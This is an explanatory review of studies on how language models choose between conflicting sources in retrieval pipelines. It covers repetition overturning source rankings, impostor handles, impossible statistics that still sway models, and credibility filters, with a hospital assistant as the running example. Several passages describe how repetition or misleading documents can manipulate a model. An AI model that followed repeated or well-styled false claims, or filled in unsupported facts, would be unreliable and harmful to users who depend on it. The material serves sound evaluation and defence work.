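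Invented documents give the cleanest comparison, but they leave out most of what makes real sources hard to judge. Han and colleagues used real pages, but their models answered 82% of the questions correctly without any page, so a correct answer in that test is weak evidence that a model followed the more trusted source. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that adding irrelevant text of matched length cut one model's order effect from 42 points to 16. An evaluator should probably use invented facts to measure the effect of a label, then check whether the effect holds with real documents and several prompts.

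Results also go out of date quickly. Most of these experiments used small open models from 2024 and 2025, and the contrast between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol shows how much can change between one developer's models. A search of 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, found no source-conflict tests for current frontier models. The search turned up OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, but no such result from either. The developers may still have run such tests, but for now a hospital choosing between these models would have to build its own.

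## Which sources do models believe by default?

A hospital's assistant will favour some sources over others even if the hospital gives it no instructions about them. A model's source preference is its tendency to favour one source over another when their content is equally good, and models presumably acquire it from human writing. Most of the open models tested so far favour governments and newspapers over individuals, which is a sensible default. But repeating a claim can reverse that preference, and models are also swayed by some cues that are poor grounds for trust, such as a precise-looking statistic.

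### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues measured source preferences in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using their 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional entities. They invented the sources too, so that what the models had learned about a real newspaper's politics or readership couldn't affect the results. The newspaper names combined a fictional town with a common American pattern, such as "The ___ Herald". The other sources were government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and people with common American names.

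Each pair has two possible answers, A and B. The source preference, SP, is how much the probability of A changes when the researchers add source names:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. SP is then 15 percentage points in the agency's favour. The researchers averaged SP over all the pairs and both orders of the tables.

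All 13 models favoured a table with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall order was governments first, then newspapers, then people and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer symbols, reworded the instruction or drew less attention to the sources. Eleven models also kept it when they could say that the question couldn't be answered.

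All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This preference disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just reacting to big numbers. Most models slightly favoured local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people. The preference for popular sources is easy to exploit, because a large following is weak evidence of accuracy and people can buy followers.

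The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any conflicting facts. They compared the replies with the models' behaviour in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of contrasting sources. In 139 of them, the stated preference went in the same direction as the behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the model clearly preferred one source when asked and clearly favoured the other in its behaviour, so here too the replies did not always match behaviour.

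### How repetition reverses the order

Schuster and colleagues then set a government table against a claim from social media that appeared more than once or had more than one source. They measured how far SP moved compared with one table on each side:

| Social media claim | Average change in SP |
|---|---|
| Same table twice, from one account | 30.04 points |
| Same table twice, from two accounts | 33.90 points |
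| One table, naming two accounts | 6.17 points |

When the table appeared twice, every model switched to the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same account. When it appeared once with two accounts named above it, the models still favored the government's claim. So the models responded mostly to how often the text appeared and very little to how many sources backed it. Relying on repetition is a mistake because a second copy from the same account adds no evidence, though a second account might.

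This can happen without a planned attack. Many pipelines cut pages into overlapping windows, so most sentences appear in two of them. If the ranker selects both windows from a wellness article and only one from a hospital's page, the article's claim appears twice in the model's input. The experiment used whole tables, so the effect may be smaller for prose, but an engineer can easily check for it.

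Repeating an unsourced claim was also enough to make models prefer it to a sourced one. The effect was strongest when neither claim had a source, which suggests that naming a source still weakens it somewhat. People have a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which hearing a statement again makes it seem more accurate.

The researchers told the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, and warned that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This moved the answers in the right direction, especially when both copies came from one account, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to its original ranking of sources.

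Deleting duplicates would solve the problem in this experiment. Deleting them is harder on the web, where copied claims often have different wording, and keeping only one copy also requires choosing which source to credit.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training, using a method called distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher was Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and the student was the same model with a small set of extra weights that training could change. Each training example had two versions. In version U, each table appeared once, and in version R, one of the tables appeared twice. Training minimised this loss:

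L = λ × KL(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + (1 − λ) × KL(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match. The λ term keeps the student close to the teacher when there is no repetition. The other term trains the student to answer, when the table is repeated, as the teacher did without the repetition. Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 70% on U, but repeating the rival table would lower this to 35%. The loss then pushes the student's probability on R back towards 70%. The researchers set λ to 0.2, so resisting repetition counted four times as much as preserving the original answers. They then trained for 200 steps on the λ term alone to recover more of the original preferences.

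The method needs no labels for which source is right, because the student learns from the teacher's preferences. The training examples used only newspapers and people as sources, while the test used governments and social media users, along with fictional entities that were not in the training examples.

The researchers combined the training with a prompt to consider credibility and averaged the results over seven runs. Repeating a table with no source originally moved SP by 45.9 points against a government table. After training, it moved SP by 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model's preference for the government table fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept 72.5% of its original preference. Between governments and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

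These are good results for less than an hour of training on one graphics card. But Gemma's original preference for governments over social media was only 3.4 points, so there was little to preserve. That preference rose to 9.1 points, perhaps because of the prompt. This kind of distillation preserves a model's existing preferences, including bad ones.

The training may also teach the model to ignore agreement that should count. Afterward, the model's responses differed less between two tables from two accounts and one table naming both accounts. That is right when one account copied the other, but independent witnesses, like the three visitors who each found the museum closed, should count separately. The researchers tested the remedy on one small model and don't know whether it works on more realistic documents.

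### Real publishers and journals

Experiments with invented sources show a model's general preferences, but deployed models mostly encounter familiar names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six developers with real news outlets, journals and online shops. Each model was shown two versions of the same content with different source names and asked which was better, for example which news story met higher journalistic standards. The researchers counted how often each source won. Larger models had stronger preferences and largely agreed with one another, while several of the smallest had hardly any preference.

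The models' preferences depended on the topic, as they should. When models chose between research papers for a seminar, those labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of their comparisons in medicine but only 19% in computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. There were odd exceptions, such as the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranking above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics. Still, these models seem to have learned something like Patrick Wilson's point that a source has authority only on certain subjects. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover a wide range of subjects.

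The models responded less sensibly to credentials. When Khan and colleagues replaced journals' names with their h5-index, a measure of citations to their recent papers, the models consistently favoured journals with higher scores. But GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, and those with more followers when it compared stories. Models also often reacted differently to an outlet's age than to its founding date, though both give the same information. Deployers who attach such facts to documents can't assume that they will push the model in the intended direction.

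Models also react to statements about who wrote a document. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) found that Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 were more likely to credit their answers to documents labelled as human-written, even when a language model had written them. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured text generated by language models, so the label and the writing itself may have opposite effects.

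A model's preference for a source can depend on which of the source's names it sees. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck. Models also showed similar preferences for names and handles that looked alike, so Khan and colleagues worry that an impostor with a convincing handle could benefit from a model's trust in the real outlet. They didn't test such an attack, but the risk is realistic because anyone can register a similar handle.

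To test how much outlet names affect models' choices between real articles, the researchers used 3,855 news events from AllSides, which collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and hiding the names changed their choices considerably. These models often gave more weight to the outlet's name than to the article itself. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models chose right-leaning articles much more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets.

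The swaps show that names influenced the choices, but not that the preference was unfair. Readers can't check most of what a news article reports, so it is reasonable to consider the outlet's record. Khan and colleagues take no position on which preferences are desirable. Deployers should worry that the preference was hard to switch off. Telling models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the bias.

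A more specific instruction worked better in a test on Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. So it seems easier to tell a model what to look for than to make it ignore a name.

It is unclear where these preferences come from. The researchers searched ten training collections for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News, for example, appeared often but ranked low. The final stages of training probably matter, since two models built on the same version of Llama had clearly different preferences.

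### Agents that choose products, hotels and papers

An agent that runs its own searches chooses among sources every time it picks a result. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers and let them search the web. This experiment covers newer models and shows how source preferences affect what people get, though choosing a hotel isn't the same as believing a claim.

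Real sites offer different things, so the researchers couldn't hold content fixed. They had a language model judge which of the user's requirements each result met, and hid each result's source from the model. They then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

They combined these comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rate chess players from their wins and losses. The model adjusts for the strength of each site's competitors, so a site doesn't score well merely because it was mostly compared with unpopular ones. A score of 10 means the agent would select a site's results 10 percentage points more often than those of an average site.

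All 12 models had preferences in all three areas, and they mostly agreed. All of them preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. The models had opposite preferences on only two of the 12 most common sites, Amazon and eBay, which GPT-5.4 nano avoided and some others preferred.

Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. The agent chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site the agent avoided, 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the preferred and avoided sites were reversed. These are medians across models and areas.

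Site names explain only part of the gap between 68% and 2%. A preferred site may also have clearer descriptions or other advantages that the list of requirements missed. To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers swapped the web addresses and site names of equally good results. Every model chose a result more often when it appeared under the preferred site's name, by 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels. The name therefore explains much of the preference in shopping and less of it elsewhere.

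Some preference for familiar shops is reasonable. An agent that skipped unknown retailers would have avoided many of the fake and counterfeit shops that chatbots recommended in Podqi's audit. Shoppers rarely list delivery of the goods as a requirement, but they all expect it. The preference is harmful when a reputable small shop meets the request better but the agent rejects it because its name is unfamiliar.

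Song and colleagues showed how training could produce such a preference. They trained three small models to choose between products from two invented shops, always rewarding the choice that better met the request. They then had the models choose between equally good products. The models chose one shop 70–75% of the time if it had offered the better product in 80% of the training examples, 25–29% of the time if it had done so in 20%, and about half the time if the two shops had been equal in training.

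A shop's record in training is real evidence, so it makes sense as a tiebreaker, but a model may rely on it instead of examining the products. The same method also weakened existing preferences. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54–63% of even comparisons, and training on balanced examples reduced this to 50–52%.

Models also used site names to fill in missing facts. If a user asked for a low price and neither result gave one, agents sometimes wrote that the preferred site was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both results reduced the preferred site's share by 3 to 28 points in five models. Telling the models that the web address had no relation to price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the other retailer was usually cheap reduced the share by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaces one unsupported assumption with another. Supplying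 the facts is better when they are available.

### Text that sounds rigorous

The way a source presents a claim can also give it more influence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same number. In one version, an analyst put customer retention at 49% while the others put it at about 82%. They changed only how the analyst supported the claim, then measured how far each model's estimate moved towards the analyst's figure, on a scale from 0 (the other sources' average) to 1 (the analyst's figure).

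Bare claims and technical jargon that didn't fit the problem had little influence. A plausible description of the method influenced models much more, which is reasonable. But adding impossible statistics had almost the same effect as adding valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. The impossible version gave a 95% confidence interval of 48.97–49.03% from 2,400 customers, but a sample of that size should give an interval about 4 points wide.

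When the models reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, at least 95% of their reviews identified the impossible interval. In the group discussion, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12–29% of cases, and often endorsed the analyst anyway. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still decided to give the analysis significant weight. Errors that required more specialised knowledge were harder to catch even in isolation, so this example shows most clearly that models can fail to use what they are able to notice.

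A general request to evaluate the sources critically had no meaningful effect. The researchers also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical tests to apply, and concluded that the checklist made models sceptical of good and bad evidence alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results fit that conclusion, since its score fell by 0.45 for impossible statistics and 0.30 for valid ones. GPT-5.4's results fit less well, since its score fell by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively, which looks fairly selective. In practice, though, nobody would know in advance which error to put on the checklist.

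Recent models also differ in which cues they use. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 almost ignored track records, but its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether reports rested on independent evidence. GPT-6 Sol relied on track records, and independence shifted its choices by less than 1 point. Track records also varied in the independence test, so independence would have little effect on a model that decided by track records alone. The order of the text affected Qwen3.5-27B more than either cue did, shifting its choices by 44 points. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore change which sources its assistant believes, even if the prompt stays the same.

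### The user and the model's memory as rival sources

A nurse might tell a hospital's AI assistant that the maximum dose is 60 mg when the drug list says 40 mg, and the model may have learned a third figure in training. Earlier work usually studied two of these sources at a time. ClashEval (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), for example, studied conflicts between what a model learned in training and outside evidence.

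In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six models two versions of a passage, one from the user and one from a database, with different answers to the same question. When the prompt put the database's passage first, the models answered incorrectly in 3–11% of cases where the database was wrong and 12–33% of cases where the user was wrong.

The models still got most answers right, probably because they already knew some of them and because many false answers fitted the passage badly. Their apparent tendency to trust humans more may partly be obedience rather than belief, since the user's message asked them to read the user's paragraphs and answer a question. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. When the user's passage came first, Vicuna was wrong in 20.1% of cases where the user was wrong and 18.6% of cases where the database was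 wrong, so most of its bias toward the user disappeared.

Their remedy finds the contradictory sentences, breaks them into single facts and checks each fact with a Google search. It then shows the model which passage scored better. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced the difference between the two error rates from 15.4 to 5.3 points on the hardest questions. It took about four seconds per question, which a nurse could tolerate. However, a Google search can't verify the contents of a hospital's private records.

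*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found the opposite preference. The study tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic, first without help and then with right or wrong statements from a user, a document or both. Models relied more on the document than on the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set.

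They measured each source's influence by how much it changed the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o mini on the common-sense questions, a correct statement from a document multiplied the odds by 18, one from a user by 12, and a correct answer in the model's own memory by 34. Memory was the strongest influence for this model, but for many of the other models it was weaker than outside statements.

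The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest because their setups differed. Li, Guo and colleagues let the user supply a whole passage and ask the model to read it, whereas Li, Li and colleagues gave user and document matching statements. The later study also found that training after the initial stage shifts models towards documents, since Llama base models relied somewhat more on users and the instruction-tuned versions relied more on documents. This preference nearly vanished when the statements sounded more natural and fitted the question. In ordinary conversation, then, how well a claim is worded may matter more than whether it comes from a user or a document.

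Most models were poor at telling good advice from bad. They accepted a source's right answer 78–90% of the time on average when their own was wrong, but kept their own right answer only 31–41% of the time when a source offered a wrong one. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can be firmer, as Claude Opus 5 was in the tests by Shapira and colleagues.

Training on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting statements made the models more resistant to wrong ones. With wrong statements in the prompt, the training raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 11% to 52%. With correct statements, it lowered accuracy from 97% to 90%, because the model also rejected more of those. On these figures, the training improves accuracy overall only if more than about 15% of the statements are wrong. The share may well be that high on web pages written to mislead, but it should be lower in a source like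 a hospital's drug list.

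## Can labels and filters make an answer follow the better source?

Most people who build RAG systems can't retrain the model, but they can control the text it receives. They can remove pages from weak sources before ranking, rank pages partly by credibility, or add a description of each source next to its text. In a study that compared all three methods, descriptions helped a little, while the other two mostly had no effect or did harm. Another study got large gains from removing weak sources, probably because its questions and filter were very different from those in the first study.

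### One conflict at three points in the pipeline

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rumour that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search returns an article from the Iranian news agency Mehr that repeats the rumour and a BBC article in which Pogba calls it "total fake". The rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check flags Mehr as untrustworthy.

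A filter looks up each page's publisher and removes pages from low-rated publishers. It removes the Mehr article, so the model reads only the BBC's account and answers that Pogba didn't quit. But this works only for publishers that somebody has rated. If an unknown site copied the Mehr article, the copy would probably pass through.

The second method keeps both articles and changes their scores:

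s = relevance + β × credibility

Suppose the Mehr article scores 0.8 for relevance, because it repeats the words of the question, and the BBC article scores 0.6. Their credibility scores are 0.2 and 0.9. With β = 0.8, the value that Ge and colleagues chose, the Mehr article gets a combined score of 0.96 and the BBC article gets 1.32, so the BBC article ranks first. However, if the pipeline passes five paragraphs to the model, both articles may still be included. The model doesn't receive their scores, so the formula then changes only the order in which it reads them.

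The effect of β also depends on the scale of the relevance scores. Scores from BM25, a common formula for matching keywords, have no fixed upper limit. If the two articles scored 12 and 9 for relevance, a credibility bonus of less than one point couldn't change their order, so a builder has to put the relevance and credibility scores on a similar scale before combining them.

Multiplying the scores avoids part of this problem. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested this with ten questions on 120 health documents, including ten they had written to mislead. The share of on-topic documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But the misleading documents still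 took 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16, and their number rose for two questions.

This result is disappointing, given that every misleading document was accurately labeled. An AI-generated document needed more than three times the similarity of a peer-reviewed one to outrank it, so those that remained presumably did so because few of the 15 candidates for that question were reliable. An attacker who gave a false page a better label would avoid the penalty.

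The third method gives the model both Pogba articles, each with a short description of its publisher's history, ownership, bias and failed fact checks, and an instruction to take these descriptions into account. Because the model has both articles, it can explain that Mehr reported the rumour and Pogba denied it. But the model may not use the descriptions, since GPT-5.4 neglected track records that it had correctly identified.

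### How the methods compared on CONFACT

Ge and colleagues built their test set, CONFACT, from 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false. They used GPT-4 to turn each claim into a yes-or-no question and collected the first ten Google results for each question in September 2024. They then used GPT-4 to classify whether each page supported or refuted the claim. They kept the 611 claims with at least one page on each side, of which 486 were false and 125 true. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of the 611.

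The annotators also rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they trusted about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. The researchers therefore used Media Bias/Fact Check's expert ratings for the experiments.

Many websites have no such rating, so the researchers also tried generating ratings automatically. For each unrated outlet, a program collected ten article titles and a Wikipedia summary, ran 42 Google searches about the outlet, and had a language model write up the results. Another prompt then sorted outlets into low, medium and high credibility to give the filter a simple rating to use. In a separate check, Ge and colleagues found this sorting matched human ratings 70% of the time.

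They tested three small open models, giving each the five most relevant paragraphs. These are the results on all 611 claims with the expert ratings, with accuracy first and then F1, both in percent:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.4 / 66.1 | 78.4 / – | 77.6 / 70.8 |
| Weak sources removed | 71.5 / 66.3 | 78.4 / 69.9 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
| Credibility added to ranking | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.6 / 65.6 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
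| Descriptions shown | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.2 / 70.5 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning before answering | 77.6 / 68.5 | 72.3 / 67.7 | 75.5 / 71.5 |
| Reasoning, with descriptions | 78.1 / 68.3 | 71.9 / 67.8 | 76.9 / 73.9 |
| Majority vote over paragraphs | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.7 / 45.9 | 79.5 / 45.8 |

(The table omits one F1 score, which the paper gives as 45.96. This is probably a misprint, because the filter gave Qwen-2 the same accuracy with an F1 of 69.9.)

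Removing weak sources changed each model's number of correct answers by at most one. Adding credibility to the ranking lowered that number by 15 to 22, while showing the models descriptions raised it by 5 to 14. Those gains are small enough to be partly luck, but all three models improved, and did so again on the 287 claims where people had confirmed a conflict. Ge and colleagues write that source information raised Llama's F1 by 10 points, but their table shows a gain of only 2 to 3 points over the same prompt without it.

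When the models reasoned before answering, descriptions helped Mistral and made almost no difference to the other two. Ge and colleagues also tried GPT-4o mini, which got five more claims right with descriptions. Other design choices mattered more. For example, splitting the evidence into single sentences instead of paragraphs lowered Llama's accuracy on the 287 claims from 72.8% to 62.4%, even with descriptions. This is probably because single sentences often lack the context needed to settle a dispute.

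Machine-written descriptions raised Llama's F1 a little further, to 69.3, when it answered directly. But when the filter used machine-made ratings, Llama's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.1%. A wrong rating probably does more damage in a filter, which deletes the page, than in a description, which the model can weigh against the text. Descriptions can still mislead the model. In one case it wrongly answered that Britain's deficit had not come down under the Conservatives, because a machine-written description presented the blog Tax Research UK as highly reliable. The fact-checkers at Full Fact had data showing that the deficit had come down.

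Even with expert descriptions, the models often followed the majority of sources. In some of the 50 Llama errors that Ge and colleagues examined, the model followed three weak sources over one strong one. This fits the earlier finding that repetition can outweigh a source's standing.

### Why majority vote looks better than it is

The last row of the table shows results when the model answers the question from each paragraph separately and the most common answer is used as the final answer. This method has the highest or nearly the highest accuracy for every model, but by far the lowest F1.

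The reason is that 80% of the claims are false. A program that answered "no" to every question would be right 486 times out of 611, an accuracy of 79.5%, without reading anything. F1 exposes this. For each possible answer, it is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and the version that Ge and colleagues use averages the scores for "yes" and "no". For the program that always answers "no", the F1 for "no" is 972/(972 + 125), or 0.89. The F1 for "yes" is 0, because the program never finds a true claim. The average is 44.3%.

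Majority vote was barely better, at about 46%. The published scores imply that each model voted "yes" only two to four times and found 2 of the 125 true claims.

The majority-vote system hardly ever answered "yes" to false claims, which it would have done often if it were repeating misinformation. Ge and colleagues say that majority vote often amplifies misinformation when misleading pages outnumber good ones, but it seems more likely that the models answered "no" to most paragraphs, whatever their source, because a single paragraph rarely establishes a claim.

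The best accuracy any method reached on the 611 claims was 80.7%, only seven more correct answers than always saying "no" would give. F1 is the better measure here, and it shows that the models did find many of the true claims.

### Can models recognise an authoritative website?

A filter needs ratings, and a model might be able to supply them itself. Yao and colleagues tested this by having five open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, rate 10,000 web domains one at a time, in pairs or in lists. The standard was PageRank, which scores a site by the links that point to it. The researchers compared each model's ranking with PageRank's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

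Given only the domain names, Qwen3-32B got the best result, 0.75, when it scored domains in pairs. Scoring a whole list in one request gave 0.74 and took much less compute. The smaller Llama models reached about 0.66.

Adding text from the websites usually made the rankings worse. When the models scored lists, Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues suggest that several long texts together dilute the model's attention and draw it towards style. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that text made almost no difference when Qwen3-32B rated one domain at a time.

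Text did help in some cases. Given only the names of social media sites, Llama 3.1 8B rated them 1.5 points above their PageRank on the ten-point scale, but adding text nearly eliminated the gap. The models apparently rated famous brands highly until they were given what users had posted. Text also helped when two domains had similar PageRanks. Qwen3-32B picked the higher-ranked one in 37% of these pairs without text and 73% with it. But 37% is strangely worse than guessing, so the size of this gain is doubtful.

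The correlation was 0.75, but the models weren't necessarily wrong where they disagreed with PageRank. The website of the education department in Xinjiang, China, has a PageRank score of 2 because few sites link to it, while Qwen3-32B gave it 9. Yao and colleagues think the model was right, and for questions about schools in Xinjiang it surely was.

The researchers ran a similar test on 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, using the number of Wikipedia language editions covering each one as the standard. The best correlations were about 0.9 for players and films and 0.53 for songs. This test measures how well models can judge fame, which doesn't help much in deciding which source to believe.

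### The 120-question filtering test

Yao and colleagues then tested whether these judgements improve answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D can effectively prevent heart disease and cancer. For each question they selected ten web pages from Bing, mixing sites with high and low PageRanks. The model rated the pages' authority from their web addresses alone, then answered from the highest-rated pages. For comparison, it also chose pages by relevance and by usefulness for answering the question.

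These are the accuracy figures when the model kept only one page:

| Model | No filter | Most relevant | Most useful | Most authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8% | 37.5% | 49.2% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 42.5% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

Choosing pages by authority raised every model's accuracy, by 6 to 18 percentage points. Qwen3-14B got 92 of the 120 questions right instead of 70. The results were similar when the models kept three or five pages. Choosing by relevance lowered accuracy for four of the five models, although Yao and colleagues write that every kind of filter improved it. The weaker sites in this collection probably addressed the exact question but answered it poorly.

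Without a filter, the prompt included all ten pages with their web addresses. The models could rank these addresses sensibly when asked, yet their answers were little better than chance. The filter helped by applying a judgement that the models didn't apply when answering.

However, the test is small, and the researchers don't report how many of the correct answers are "yes". If most are "no", a filter could raise accuracy partly by making the models say "no" more often, as majority vote did on CONFACT.

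### Why the two studies disagree about filtering

The two studies used different kinds of questions. Ge and colleagues used claims from fact-checkers and took whatever Google returned, so the weaker source was not necessarily the one in error. Google's ranking may also have already pushed down some of the worst pages. Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which they expected weak sites to mislead, and made sure that each question had both strong and weak sites. Filtering by authority can help much more with such questions. Their models also had more room to improve, since they started at 51–58% rather than 71–78%.

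The filters also removed very different amounts. The CONFACT filter deleted only sources with a low rating, so it kept the many sources that had no expert rating. It probably deleted few of the paragraphs that mattered, since it changed few results. The other filter rated every address and discarded between five and nine of the ten pages. Its ratings came from a model's estimate of each site's reputation, not from reviewers' assessments of its reporting. A model can therefore rate a hospital or a ministry, which a service that reviews news outlets may never have rated.

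Finally, removing a page can remove useful evidence. Ge and colleagues argue that a credible source may not contain the most relevant evidence, and that a model sometimes needs to see a misleading claim to refute it. In their pipeline, lower-ranked paragraphs replaced the removed ones, so a reliable paragraph that didn't address the claim may have replaced a weaker one that did.

An experiment without conflicting sources suggests how much accuracy can fall when a filter removes pages. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked small models 1,900 questions about invented events. They supplied only documents from which GPT-4o could work out the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% correctly from one document and 87.8% from five documents of different kinds, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry.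 A filter that removed all blog posts would have lost part of that gain. But the same model did much better with a single encyclopedia entry (85%) than with a single social media document (62%), so keeping only the best source may reduce accuracy less than the 72.6% average suggests.

The two studies do differ in design, but the claim that those differences explain their opposite results is an inference. Neither team ran the other's filter or used the other's questions, and Ge and colleagues didn't test their explanations separately. Running both filters on both sets of questions would show which difference matters most. Until then, a strong filter seems reasonable for subjects where weak sites are common and usually wrong, but risky for news, where an obscure outlet may have the only relevant report.

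### What the builder of a closed system can do

Filtering on known facts works much better than filtering on estimated credibility. A hospital, for example, knows which of its own documents are in force, so it doesn't have to estimate whether a page is credible.

Similarity scores can't identify the better source. When a policy changes from 30 days to 60 days, both versions match a question about it almost equally well, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval with 869 questions about software manuals that exist in many versions. With ordinary retrieval, models answered 34–58% of them correctly, depending on the model. When the system identified the document and version a question was about and searched only that version, accuracy rose to 79–87%. On amended British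 laws, it rose from 21–26% to 65–70%. Most of the questions were designed to depend on versions, so the gain would be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions.

The method doesn't need the graph database in which the researchers stored the versions. With GPT-5.4 mini, a plain filter on version labels did about as well, at 85.5% against 86.1%. The labels must record the order of versions as well as their dates, because two versions can come out on the same day, as Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 did.

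Questions about changes need more than labels and filters. If a nurse asks when the maximum dose went down, the answer may be in neither the old drug list nor the new one. Stuhlmann and colleagues' system compares consecutive versions in advance and stores each difference as a separate record. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 59% to 86% on questions about changes that no document stated. A hospital should therefore archive its old lists, outside the assistant's normal search, so that it can still answer such questions.

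It should also name one official document for each topic, such as the drug list for doses, and have the assistant search there first. If the list doesn't cover the question, the assistant can search the wiki. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar rule for larger collections. The system goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops when it has consulted a set number. It skips any source without a relevant answer, so the prompt doesn't fill up with reliable pages that don't address the question. It then takes a vote among the answers, giving more weight to those from more reliable sources.

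The system estimates reliability by checking the sources against one another. It starts by giving each source an equal vote on a set of test questions, measures how often each one agrees with the winning answer, adjusts the weights and repeats. This is useful when nobody knows which sources are good. In a hospital it could backfire, because if five departments had copies of last year's dose, their agreement would make them look reliable. The hospital can rank its sources itself instead.

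Removing copies prevents that problem with almost no loss of accuracy. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one copy of a document and 72.1% with five, and paraphrased copies didn't help either. Copies often come from the pipeline itself. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that systems that combine keyword search with similarity search often retrieve the same document with both. A program can catch these copies by comparing document identifiers.

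Near-copies need more care. According to *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026), the main difficulty is recognising real duplicates without discarding passages that merely cover the same topic. Drug lists are especially dangerous because two versions may be identical except for one dose. A program that deletes near-copies could easily keep the old list and delete the new one, so the hospital should identify the current version before removing duplicates.

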